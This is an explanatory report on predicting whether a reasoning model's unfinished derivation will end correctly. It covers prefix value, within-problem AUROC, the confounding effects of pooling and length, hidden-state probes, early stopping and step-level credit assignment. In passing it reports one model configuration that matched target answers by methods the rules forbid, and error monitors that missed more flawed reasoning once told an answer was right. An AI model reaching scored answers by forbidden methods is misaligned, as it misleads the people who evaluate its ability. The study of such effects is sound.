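# Judging Long Reasoning Before It Ends: Delayed Outcomes, Intermediate Confidence and Credit Assignment

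## Background: long derivations judged only by their final answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a derivation before it gives a final answer. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then uses the extended text to compute the next probabilities. A trace is one complete derivation, including its final answer, and a prefix is the part of a trace written so far. Because the draws are random, a model that works on the same problem twice will usually write two different traces, which may end in different answers.

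A person or a program compares a trace's final answer with a reference answer and records the outcome as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. This comparison has to wait until the trace ends, which may take tens of thousands of tokens. The people who run and train these models would often like to act sooner, by stopping a derivation that is going wrong or rewarding the step that made one go right. Both require judging a prefix of the trace, and the evidence on how good such judgments can be is mixed.

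### One count, two derivations

Suppose we ask a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, including those divisible by both. The model writes two traces.

| Line | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The multiples of 3 run from 3 to 99, so there are 33. | There are 20 multiples of 5, the last being 100. |
| 2 | The multiples of 5 run from 5 to 100, so there are 20. | There are 33 multiples of 3, the last being 99. |
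| 3 | Multiples of 15 are on both lists, and there are 6. | A number on both lists is a multiple of 15; there are 6. |
| 4 | The two lists have 33 + 20 = 53 entries. | Together the lists have 20 + 33 = 53 entries. |
| 5 | The 6 shared numbers are on both lists, so subtract them once: 53 − 6 = 47. | The 6 shared numbers are on both lists, so subtract them twice: 53 − 12 = 41. |
| Answer | 47 | 41 |

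The correct answer is 47. Version B ends up answering a different question, how many numbers are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5, for which 41 would be right. But every statement in both versions is true through line 4, and a teacher who saw only those lines would give both full marks. Real traces are messier, with false starts and corrections, and a fatal mistake can just as easily occur in line 1 and go unnoticed until much later, or never be noticed at all.

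### What an answer check covers

Some final answers are easy to check. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that many researchers use to test models, is a whole number from 0 to 999. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) scored models on it with a parser that reads only the last explicit answer claim in a response, even when that claim is malformed. Harder problems have answers that people can write in many equivalent ways. MathArena, a platform that evaluates models on mathematics, used a symbolic-algebra parser until August 2026, then switched to a language model that compares the final answer with the reference. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that this judge agreed with the true label on 99.65% of past responses.

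So the comparison is a nearly reliable check of the final answer, but it doesn't check lines 1 to 4. If version A had miscounted 34 multiples of 3 and 7 multiples of 15, 34 + 20 − 7 would still be 47, and the trace would pass with two errors. Version B fails even though it has four true lines.

A model can reach the expected answer by a lucky guess or a forbidden method. In one trace that *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) examines, a small model goes off on a long tangent and then seems to reach its answer by a lucky guess, probably helped by contest answers tending to be whole numbers. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 113 mostly unsolved research problems with automatic checks. One configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol produced 50 solutions that matched the target numbers using methods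 the rules forbid, so numerical agreement alone would have badly overstated its ability.

Knowing the outcome can even make it harder to judge the steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested eight monitors, models that look for reasoning errors in a trace, with and without information about whether the final answer was right. On traces with a wrong answer, the information raised the share of errors they caught by an average of about 30 percentage points. On traces that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, six of the eight monitors caught fewer errors with the information than without it, even though the prompt said that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

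Formal proof is a partial exception, because a lucky guess cannot pass a check of every inference. *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) asked models to prove that two programs compute the same sequence of integers. The models wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each inference. But the check still comes only after the model has submitted a whole proof, and it doesn't cover the reasoning the model wrote before reaching that proof.

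### How long the wait is

Trace length depends heavily on the problem and the model. The table lists the figures above alongside those from *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), which ran three open models on the 2025 AIME.

| Task | Models | Tokens per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, two settings | median about 3,100 and 3,400 | Moon |
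| AIME 2025 | three open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters | average 14,556 to 22,613 | Xu and colleagues |
| Research mathematics, mostly unsolved | nine frontier configurations | average 22,200 to 80,300 | Wang and colleagues |
| Proofs that two programs agree | three general-purpose models | median 60,800 to 114,000 | Lin and Chen |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Moon's medians count hidden reasoning tokens and leave out the few calls that used none, while the other rows count the model's output. Still, the longest attempts have roughly as many words as a novel, and each gets one bit of feedback. Some attempts hit the token limit before finishing, as did 71 of the 200 that GLM-5.2 made at the program proofs, where the limit was 131,072 tokens.

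Length alone is an unreliable early sign that an attempt will fail. Incorrect attempts were longer on average than correct ones in every model for which Wang and colleagues compared the two. For GPT-5.6 Sol Max, the averages were 39,900 and 18,400 tokens. But these averages mix easy and hard problems, and hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers. On a single problem, the relation can reverse. Moon describes one problem, chosen afterwards as an illustration, on which Claude Sonnet 5 answered wrongly on some cheap calls and correctly on a call that cost about 600 times as much.

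Much of what follows relies on open models because the companies that sell proprietary models return only summaries of the models' reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of its study of reasoning traces for this reason.

### The claim, and a way to score it

This report examines the claim that a model's confidence partway through a trace cannot distinguish traces that will reach a correct answer from those that won't. The most common measure is token confidence, which is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few candidates for the next token.

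In the counting example, token confidence would probably be high through the first four lines of both versions. It might dip in line 5, just before "once" or "twice". But the dip would come before the model samples that word, so it would look much the same in both traces. After "twice", token confidence would probably be high as the model computes 53 − 12 = 41.

Some findings fit the claim. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) slid a 64-token window along traces from three benchmarks and found that confidence generally separated correct from incorrect traces better the closer the window was to the end. This leaves room for a weaker signal earlier in the trace. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured signs of uncertainty in the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-8B, and reports such a signal. Correct and incorrect traces started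 out alike, but the correct ones then stayed somewhat less uncertain throughout, with a sharp shift toward confidence near the end. As with length, an average over several hundred problems may partly reflect which problems were easy.

The remedy is to compare traces only with other traces for the same problem. Within-problem AUROC does this. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but counting pairs is all it takes.) Say a model has written four traces for the counting problem, two ending in 47 and two in 41. Halfway through, some score gave the correct traces 0.9 and 0.6 and the incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.4. There are four ways to pair a correct trace with an incorrect one:

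- 0.9 against 0.7: the correct trace scores higher
- 0.9 against 0.4: the correct trace scores higher
- 0.6 against 0.7: the correct trace scores lower
- 0.6 against 0.4: the correct trace scores higher

The correct trace scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half a win, so if the last incorrect trace had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, the AUROC would be 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

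Values can also fall below 0.5, which means that the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. *ThinkRouter* (2026) reports a pattern that could produce such values. It studied models that reason "latently", feeding blends of several tokens back into themselves instead of single sampled tokens. In most of its comparisons, traces with wrong answers contained fewer low-confidence steps than traces with right answers.

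### Being sure and being right

Although the outcome arrives only at the end of a trace, the model often settles on an answer well before then. Xu and colleagues interrupted traces at regular points, prompted the model for an answer, and measured how widely it spread its probability over the tokens of that answer. The spread collapsed abruptly, about 30% to 34% of the way through on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. Fewer than 20% of the answers were correct before the collapse and more than 60% were correct afterwards, but many of the answers the model had settled on were still wrong.

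A model's confidence can also rise at the same pace whether its answer is right or wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that a vision-language model gave to its eventual answer as it reasoned. The curves for correct and incorrect traces were close together throughout. In the counting example, a model halfway through line 5 of version B may be as confident in 41 as a model at the same point in version A is in 47. Only comparing them with the reference answer, which comes from outside the trace, shows which is correct.

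### Acting at run time

The claim matters in two practical settings, one of which is choosing among unfinished traces. The usual starting point for this choice is majority voting, in which the operator samples several traces for a problem and returns the most common final answer. If five traces end in 47, 41, 47, 47 and 53, the operator returns 47. This method does not require judging any prefix, but the operator must generate all five traces in full.

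Pruning stops some traces before they finish, which saves part of that computation for the others. A good pruning rule needs an estimate of prefix value, the probability that the same model, continuing from this prefix in the same way, reaches a correct answer. If the claim holds for token confidence, a rule based on token confidence discards good traces about as readily as bad ones, at least until late in the trace, when there is little computation left to save.

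Early answering concerns a single trace. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software picks a stopping position, appends a marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model answer from the prefix. The relevant measure is current-answer accuracy, the probability that the model would answer correctly if stopped now. This can differ a lot from prefix value. If version A is stopped after line 4, the model may well answer 53, which is wrong, even though most continuations from that point might subtract the 6 and finish at 47.

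Waiting is also risky, because further reasoning can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues stopped reasoning traces at different points and checked the answer at each. After a point that gave the right answer, between 0.8% and 20.6% of the answers at later points on the same trace were wrong, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Acting in training

The other setting is training, where a developer lets a model write traces and then adjusts it to make some of them more likely. The simplest signal is an outcome reward, given once at the end and based on whether the final answer is correct. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to that outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem and states it in standard reinforcement learning terms: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far,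 the action is the next token, and the reward comes only in the final state.

Training uses the advantage, meaning how much better than expected a trace or step turned out, more than the raw reward. If the model solves the counting problem half the time, version A has an advantage of 0.5 and version B has an advantage of -0.5. GRPO, a widely used training method, assigns the same advantage to every token of a trace. It therefore makes the first four lines more likely in version A and less likely in version B, though their content is identical. These opposing effects should partly cancel over many traces, and Zhang calls the approach a crude approximation that still works for shorter traces. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, and every token in such a trace would get the same advantage.

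The alternative is to score the steps. A process reward model is a separate model that developers train to score the steps or prefixes of a derivation; a good one would rate lines 1 to 4 highly in both versions and give line 5 in version B a low score. A critic is a network that learns alongside the model and predicts prefix value. Both supply feedback before the final answer exists, so both depend on the prefix containing some information about the ending. Zhang's survey treats their scores as proxies unless someone has calibrated them against what happens when the model continues from the prefix, or when a different step replaces the original. A wrong score also does more harm in training than at run time. A pruning rule that scores a prefix wrongly loses one trace, whereas a process reward model with a consistent bias trains the model to write whatever the bias rewards.

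## What a partial derivation can reveal about its ending

By probability theory, the prefix value limits how much a prefix can reveal about how its trace will end. The limit is the same for a person, a program or another language model.

### Prefix value and its changes

Write Y for the outcome (1 or 0) and Vₜ for the prefix value after step t, where a step can be a token, a line or a paragraph:

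Vₜ = E[Y | prefix up to step t]

Because Y is either 0 or 1, this expected value is the probability that the trace ends correct. V₀ is the model's success rate on the problem before it writes anything. At the last step, n, the answer has been written, so Vₙ equals Y. Continuing in the same way includes keeping the same sampling settings and token limit, since a tighter limit can lower a prefix's value even if its text is the same.

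In the counting example, suppose that the first four lines of every trace are true, and that on line 5 the model writes "once" or "twice" with equal probability and never revisits the choice. The prefix value stays at 0.5 through line 4 and then jumps to 1 or 0. Until then, even a judge who knows that the answer is 47 can only give the trace even odds of reaching it.

The average of 1 and 0 is 0.5, the value before the jump. From any prefix, the next value, averaged over the possible next steps, equals the present value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves the property for reasoning traces as Proposition 1. The proof is that averaging Y over everything that could follow the next step, and then over the possible next steps, gives the same number as averaging Y over everything that could follow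 now. The result holds however well or badly the model reasons. If a model tends to abandon correct answers, Vₜ already includes that tendency.

The property fixes the average change in value but allows most changes to go in the same direction. Lewis (2023) makes this point about forecasters in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. A rational forecaster's probabilities often move steadily one way because a likely small change in that direction is balanced by an unlikely large change in the other. Take a derivation of ten steps, each with a 5% risk of an error that the model never repairs. Its value starts at 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60. A correct first step raises the value to 0.63 and an error drops it to 0, so the average after that step is still 0.95 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.60. Yet in about 60% of traces the value rises at every step until it reaches 1. A score that usually rises can therefore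 still be a good estimate of prefix value.

### How much the prefix has settled

Before the model starts, the variance of the outcome is V₀(1 − V₀), which is largest, at 0.25, when the success rate is 50%. The expected squared changes in prefix value add up to exactly this amount:

Var(Y) = E[(V₁ − V₀)²] + E[(V₂ − V₁)²] + … + E[(Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁)²]

The products of different changes drop out of the sum because a later change averages zero whatever the earlier ones were. *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity and builds a training method on it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) had already shown the general form, that when someone updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the expected movement of the beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This limits how much a prefix value can move on average. A move from 0.3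 to 0.7 adds 0.16 to the sum, and the expected total is only 0.25 for a problem with a 50% success rate, so traces on that problem must average fewer than two such moves.

Cutting the sum off at step t leaves Var(Vₜ), the variance of the prefix value across traces for the same problem. The share of the outcome's variance that the prefix has settled by then is

Var(Vₜ) / Var(Y)

The share starts at 0, never falls and ends at 1. The unsettled remainder is the average of Vₜ(1 − Vₜ). The outcome of an individual trace can still become less certain, for instance when Vₜ drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

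If a model solves a problem half the time, Var(Y) is 0.25. Suppose the prefix value halfway through is 0.45 for half the traces and 0.55 for the other half. Both values are 0.05 from the average, so the prefix value's variance is 0.0025, and the first half of the reasoning accounts for 1% of the outcome's variance. If the two values are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the prefix value's variance is 0.16 and the share is 64%.

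These numbers also determine how well anyone can rank the traces. In the 0.45/0.55 case, 55% of the traces that end correct have the higher value, compared with 45% of those that end incorrect. If we draw one trace from each group, the correct one has the higher value with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and the two tie with probability 0.495. Counting ties as half, the within-problem AUROC is 0.3025 + 0.2475 = 0.55. The same calculation for 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

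| Equally likely prefix values halfway | Variance settled | Best possible AUROC | Average value, traces that end correct | Average value, traces that end incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 16% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 64% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The middle row is a warning about reading AUROC values. A score that reaches 0.70 sounds respectable, but here 84% of the variance still lies ahead. (Other distributions of prefix value would pair the shares and AUROCs somewhat differently.)

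This is the best possible AUROC for a score computed from the prefix. Suppose two separately sampled traces have prefix values a and b. The chance that only the first ends correct is a(1 − b), and the chance that only the second does is b(1 − a). The first chance is larger exactly when a is larger than b, so if exactly one trace ends correct, it is more likely to be the one with the higher prefix value. Ordering any pair the other way can therefore only lower the AUROC. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* gives the general theorem that no score computed from the same information ranks better than the probability of a positive outcome given that information.

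Access to the model's internals doesn't raise the ceiling. Researchers often train a probe, a small network that predicts something from the model's internal activations, or hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model computes these activations from the prefix. They therefore contain no more information than the prefix does about the tokens the model has yet to draw. A score can also reach the ceiling without being a probability. Any increasing function of Vₜ ranks traces in the same order as Vₜ, so a high AUROC does not mean that traces scored 0.8 succeed 80% of the time.

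### Still open, or settled and missed

A midway score can predict the outcome poorly for two reasons. The outcome may still be open, in which case no score would do much better. Or the prefix may have largely settled the outcome, but the score doesn't reflect this.

A low AUROC alone cannot show whether the prefix contains little information about the outcome or the score misses information that is there. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.58 on a problem with a 50% success rate. In one case, half the prefixes have a 0.42 chance of ending correct, the other half have a 0.58 chance, and the score separates them perfectly. In another, the chances are 0.1 and 0.9, but the score is high for only 60% of the traces at 0.9 and for 40% of those at 0.1. Traces with a high score then end correct with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the AUROC is again 0.58. The score accounts for about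 2.6% of the outcome's variance in both cases, but a better score at the same point could account for another 61% in the second case and nothing more in the first.

Telling which situation holds requires an estimate of prefix value that does not depend on the score, usually made by completing the same prefix many times. Subhnil and colleagues made such estimates for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems and found signs of both causes. Some incorrect traces started out recoverable and then passed a step after which the estimated chance of success never rose above 10%. The median position of that step was 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one, so a score at the halfway point would usually have come too early to reflect it. However, the chance of success was usually already low just before the step, so most of these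 traces did not lose good odds in a single step.

The activations from the same traces also contained information that one probe did not use. In the larger model, a probe trained on final-answer correctness gave 81% of these unrecoverable traces at least even odds of being correct, although their prefix values were near zero by the end. It made the same mistake on 47% of the incorrect traces that had stayed recoverable throughout. A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations of incorrect traces, tended to score the recoverable traces higher. The probability that an unrecoverable trace outscored a recoverable one was 0.76 with the first probe and 0.40 with the second. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the training labels, because the probes also differed in design and training schedule. For about half the traces, the "final" activations also came from a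 slightly earlier step.

Subhnil and colleagues prove that an ideal probe trained on final outcomes predicts the prefix value exactly if its inputs retain everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome. If the inputs lose some of that information, the ideal probe predicts an average over all the prefixes that produce the same inputs. A trace that is bound to fail can then receive a high prediction because it shares its inputs with many traces that are likely to succeed. A real probe with limited training data may not predict even this average accurately.

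### Confidence, the current answer and the prefix value

Token confidence is about the next word, current-answer accuracy is about an answer given now, and prefix value is about an answer given later. The table shows how the three might differ in the counting example.

| Moment in the trace | Token confidence | Current-answer accuracy | Prefix value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "33 + 20 = 53" | high | low; the model may answer 53 | about 0.5 |
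| Just before "once" or "twice" | low | low | about 0.5 |
| After "twice", computing 53 − 12 | high | near 0 | near 0, unless the model later corrects itself |
| After 47, beginning an optional check | low | near 1 | near 1 |

The third row shows a wrong step that is fluent, and longer traces can commit to a wrong answer in the same way. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* measured how often new continuations from a prefix reach the original trace's final answer. Agreement was not always higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and some models seem to have settled on a wrong answer very early. When that happens, the continuations agree but the prefix value is close to zero.

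Low confidence in the next token can be just as uninformative. At the start of the counting problem, the model may assign similar probabilities to "The" and "There", although the choice doesn't affect the answer. A hard derivation may have several good next steps, which spreads the probability over many tokens even if all of them lead to the right answer. Yang and colleagues describe a similar pattern late in traces, where a model remains uncertain about how to phrase a redundant check although the prefix value is already near 1. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model by starting new branches where the outcome was most uncertain, it averaged 48.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 46.6% when they branched where the next token was most uncertain.

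Prefix value differs from current-answer accuracy when the model repairs its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which a small reasoning model already had the correct answer and inserted a sentence claiming that a particular wrong answer was right. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, 32.2% of the answers were correct. When they let the model continue, it ended correct 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the insertion. This makes it hard to treat a wrong current answer as a sign that the trace will end wrong.

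A researcher who completes a prefix many times can record how often each final answer comes up, as well as the share of endings that are correct. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) does this at successive points along the trace and calls the resulting sequence of distributions the answer-distribution trajectory. If the correct answer is 47, and 16 continuations of a prefix end in 47 ten times, in 41 five times and in 53 once, the estimated prefix value is 10/16. The remaining probability is estimated at 5/16 for 41 and 1/16 for 53.

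The full distribution matters because entropy, the standard measure of how spread out it is, doesn't show which answer has the most support. A prefix with 90% of its continuations ending in 47 and 10% in 41 has the same entropy as one with the percentages reversed. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ran sixteen open models on four benchmarks, with 16 continuations at each checkpoint. Traces for the same question with similar entropy profiles could still differ in whether the correct answer was in the lead. The distribution also affects majority voting. A correct answer with 40% of the continuations will probably win a vote among enough of them if the rest scatter over many wrong answers, but it will probably lose if the rest share one wrong answer.

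One study sorts reasoning traces by when the correct answer leads, meaning when it is the model's most likely final answer. In a "rescue", the correct answer starts behind but finishes in the lead, and the trace is correct. In an "escape", it starts in the lead but loses it, and the trace is wrong. In a "stochastic miss", the correct answer still leads at the last checkpoint, but the model happens to sample a wrong one. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these types. The traces were short, with a limit of 600 tokens. Some apparent changes of leader are probably noise, because 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of each distribution.

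### Testing stated beliefs

Prefix value is a martingale by definition, but the beliefs a model expresses along the way don't have to be. We can test whether they are without reference answers. If the beliefs are good forecasts given everything so far, their current level should not help us predict their average change.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a regression. A judge model read the reasoning and rated, between 0 and 1, how strongly it favoured a given conclusion at each stage. The Martingale Score is the slope of the change in belief against the earlier belief:

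change in belief = intercept + slope × earlier belief + error

The slope relating a model's current belief to its next change in belief should be zero. A slope of 0.1 means that a belief that starts 10 percentage points higher gains one more point at the next step. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups across forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers. He et al. call this belief entrenchment because models tended to move further towards whatever they already favoured.

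Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a positive slope, because a rating that is too high by chance tends to fall at the next reading, which pushes the slope below zero. A positive slope might mean either that the early beliefs were too moderate or that the later ones were too extreme. In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, which suggests that the later beliefs were too extreme. The paper decisions did not show this relation.

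A model's computed answer probabilities can fail the test too. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with its previous answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to give each answer next, whether or not that answer is correct, so their stability shows only that the model is consistent with itself.

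The test can show that a score is not the prefix value, but passing is very weak evidence that it is. Zhou and colleagues note that a readout that always gives the same wrong number passes perfectly.

### Curves sorted by the ending

Many papers plot the average score along the trace, with one curve for traces that ended correctly and another for those that ended incorrectly. *From Stories to Features* compared its traces this way. Because the traces are sorted by their endings, an early gap between the curves doesn't prove that someone could have told the two groups apart at that point.

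Sorting creates a trend in each group even though prefix value has none overall. Traces that move up are more likely to end correct, so the correct group contains more than its share of upward moves. From a prefix with value Vₜ, the averages at the next step are:

- among traces that end correct: Vₜ + Var(Vₜ₊₁ | prefix) / Vₜ
- among traces that end incorrect: Vₜ − Var(Vₜ₊₁ | prefix) / (1 − Vₜ)

Suppose a trace's value, meaning its probability of ending correctly, is 0.5 and moves to 0.45 or 0.55 with equal chance. After the move, the average value is 0.505 among traces that end correctly and 0.495 among those that don't. These averages differ even though every trace had the same prefix before the move and the direction of the move was impossible to predict.

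For a single problem, the gap between the average prefix values of correct and incorrect traces equals the share of variance settled by that point. The last two columns of the earlier table differ by 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64, matching the 1%, 16% and 64%. A gap therefore shows that the prefix contains some information, but a large sample can make a tiny amount look impressive. With 800 correct and 800 incorrect traces, each with a prefix value of 0.45 or 0.55, the gap of 0.01 would be about four standard errors, and a plot would show two clearly separated curves. An operator who used these values to pick between a correct and an incorrect trace would still choose wrongly 45% of the time.

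Labels on individual steps can also depend on what happens later. Subhnil and colleagues locate the step at which a trace became unrecoverable by checking that the estimated chance of success stayed low at every later checkpoint, which can't be done from the prefix alone. This step is defined by the highest prefix value from that point to the end of the trace. They prove that no function of the prefix can recover that quantity exactly wherever the later values could still turn out differently.

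## Testing whether a midway score separates good traces from bad

The accuracy of a voting method that uses a score, like a gap between average curves, is a poor guide to how well the score separates correct from incorrect traces. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five traces for one problem, four of which end in the same wrong answer. If the correct trace scores 2 and each of the others scores 1, the score ranks the traces perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins a score-weighted vote by 4 to 2. It would also win if the five scores were shuffled among the traces, so the result of the vote can't show how well the score separates them.

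A direct test compares scores with outcomes. The procedure below combines precautions from several studies:

1. Sample many traces for each problem, all with the same settings.
2. Keep the problems that have both correct and incorrect traces.
3. Compare each trace only with other traces for the same problem.
4. If the score needs training, keep all traces for a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data.
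5. Compute the score at fixed token counts, such as 1,000 or 4,000 tokens, and not at fractions of the trace.
6. Rank the same traces by length alone, shortest first, and compare the AUROCs.
7. Remove the part of the score that length explains, and compute the AUROC again.
8. Report confidence intervals that treat problems, not traces, as the independent observations.

The number of traces per problem matters because a problem is useful only if its sample includes both correct and incorrect traces. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, a sample of 4 traces has only a 19% chance of including both. The chance is 56% with 16 traces and 96% with 64. If the other problems are dropped, the result applies only to problems that the model solves some of the time.

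### How pooling makes a useless score look good

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also show what goes wrong without step 3. Suppose a model writes ten traces for an easy problem and ten for a hard one, and all traces for the same problem get the same score.

| Problem | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Score of every trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Within each problem every comparison is a tie, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5. If we pool the twenty traces, there are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair a correct trace with an incorrect one:

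- 81 pairs match a correct trace of the easy problem with an incorrect trace of the hard one, and the correct trace scores higher
- 1 pair matches the correct trace of the hard problem with the incorrect trace of the easy one, and the correct trace scores lower
- 18 pairs come from the same problem and tie

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the score cannot help anyone choose between two traces for the same problem. (It could still help an operator decide which problems need more traces.)

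Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99. If a study samples only one trace per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC contains no comparisons within a problem at all.

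Even with many traces per problem, λ is usually tiny, because most pairs contain traces from different problems. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues averaged token confidence over complete traces from five models on AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under 1% of the correct–incorrect pairs came from the same problem. The pooled AUROC was 0.797, but the AUROC for same-problem pairs was 0.584. Ranking all the same-problem pairs perfectly would have raised the pooled AUROC by only about 0.004.

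Differences in problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The score doesn't use the text of the trace or the problem, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range that several papers report for probes of a model's internal activations.

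Bulut then rebuilt one such probe, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 traces each. The probe read activations after only four tokens of reasoning and reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original work. On the 22 problems with enough outcomes of both kinds, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. It had apparently learned to recognise hard problems, and after four tokens it could not tell which traces on the same problem would succeed.

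### Training a score and choosing where to cut

A trained score can also rely on details specific to one problem. In the counting example, a probe trained on some of the traces could learn that "twice" goes with a wrong answer. It would then do very well on the other traces for that problem, but what it learned wouldn't apply to a new one. Keeping all traces for a problem on the same side of the split prevents this.

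The probe can still learn mainly to detect difficulty, since that is the easiest way to predict outcomes in a mixed training set. Bulut therefore trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average activations, so that only differences between traces remained. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after 4 tokens and 0.556 after 32. An operator has to start several traces for a problem before making the same subtraction, and so can't use this kind of score on a single trace.

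The choice of where to cut the traces can also leak information about whether they are correct. Computing a score "halfway" through a trace requires knowing its final length, which is related to correctness. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* aligns traces by their final tokens, which is reasonable for studying finished traces but impossible while the model is still writing. Even "the first 10%" depends on the final length, since it covers 500 tokens of a 5,000-token trace and 3,000 tokens of a 30,000-token one.

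Fixed token counts avoid this, but some traces will have finished before the cut. Including them would mix judgments of prefixes with judgments of complete traces, which already have answers, but leaving them out skews the sample toward longer traces. Researchers should therefore report how many traces and problems remain at each cut.

### Length as a rival explanation

Length should also be compared among traces for the same problem. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 traces for each question. For a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on three mathematics contests, the shortest trace gave the correct answer to 63.4% of questions, a random trace to 47.7% and the longest to 28.9%. The order was the same for the other three models tested, but their shortest traces beat random ones by only 2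 to 5 percentage points.

For a given problem, shorter traces are more often correct, at least in competition mathematics, but the relation is not linear. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that the shortest sampled response was correct for more than 60% of questions, but that very brief responses often lacked the reasoning needed to reach a correct answer. On the hardest third of the GPQA questions, Hassid and colleagues found that correct traces were on average as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer. Bulut describes two problems on which the failing traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning.

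Length is a serious rival because so many things grow with it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in traces by Qwen3-8B. The count looked like a good measure of doubt, with an AUROC of 0.807. Once Althoubi removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474. A long trace simply has more room for hedging words. (These AUROCs seem to pool traces from different problems, so difficulty probably contributed to the first one as well.)

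There are several ways to remove length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, works within problems:

- subtract the problem's average score from each trace's score, and the problem's average log length from each trace's log length
- fit one slope, across all problems, that predicts the score differences from the length differences
- compute the within-problem AUROC from what the slope leaves unexplained

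If traces twice as long as is typical for their problem tend to score 0.3 lower, this method adds 0.3 back to their scores. *U-Space* (2026) instead compares only traces of similar length. It also reports an experiment that kept the question and answer fixed and inserted longer and longer counting sequences before the answer. The uncertainty scores changed, and because the counting was irrelevant to the question, any systematic change must have come from the added tokens.

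An AUROC near 0.5 after this correction means that the score adds no information about correctness beyond length. The score may still be related to correctness. If hesitation causes both low confidence and long traces, correcting for length also removes some of the evidence of hesitation. A single slope may also fail to remove all of a curved relation between score and length.

The correction needs care with midway scores. At a fixed token count all prefixes are equally long, so a score can't merely measure the length so far. It might still predict how much the model has left to write, which would be useful because the final length is still unknown. But an operator who runs traces in parallel can favour short ones without any score, by taking the first few that finish, so a midway score is worth computing only if it improves on that method.

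### How wide the intervals should be

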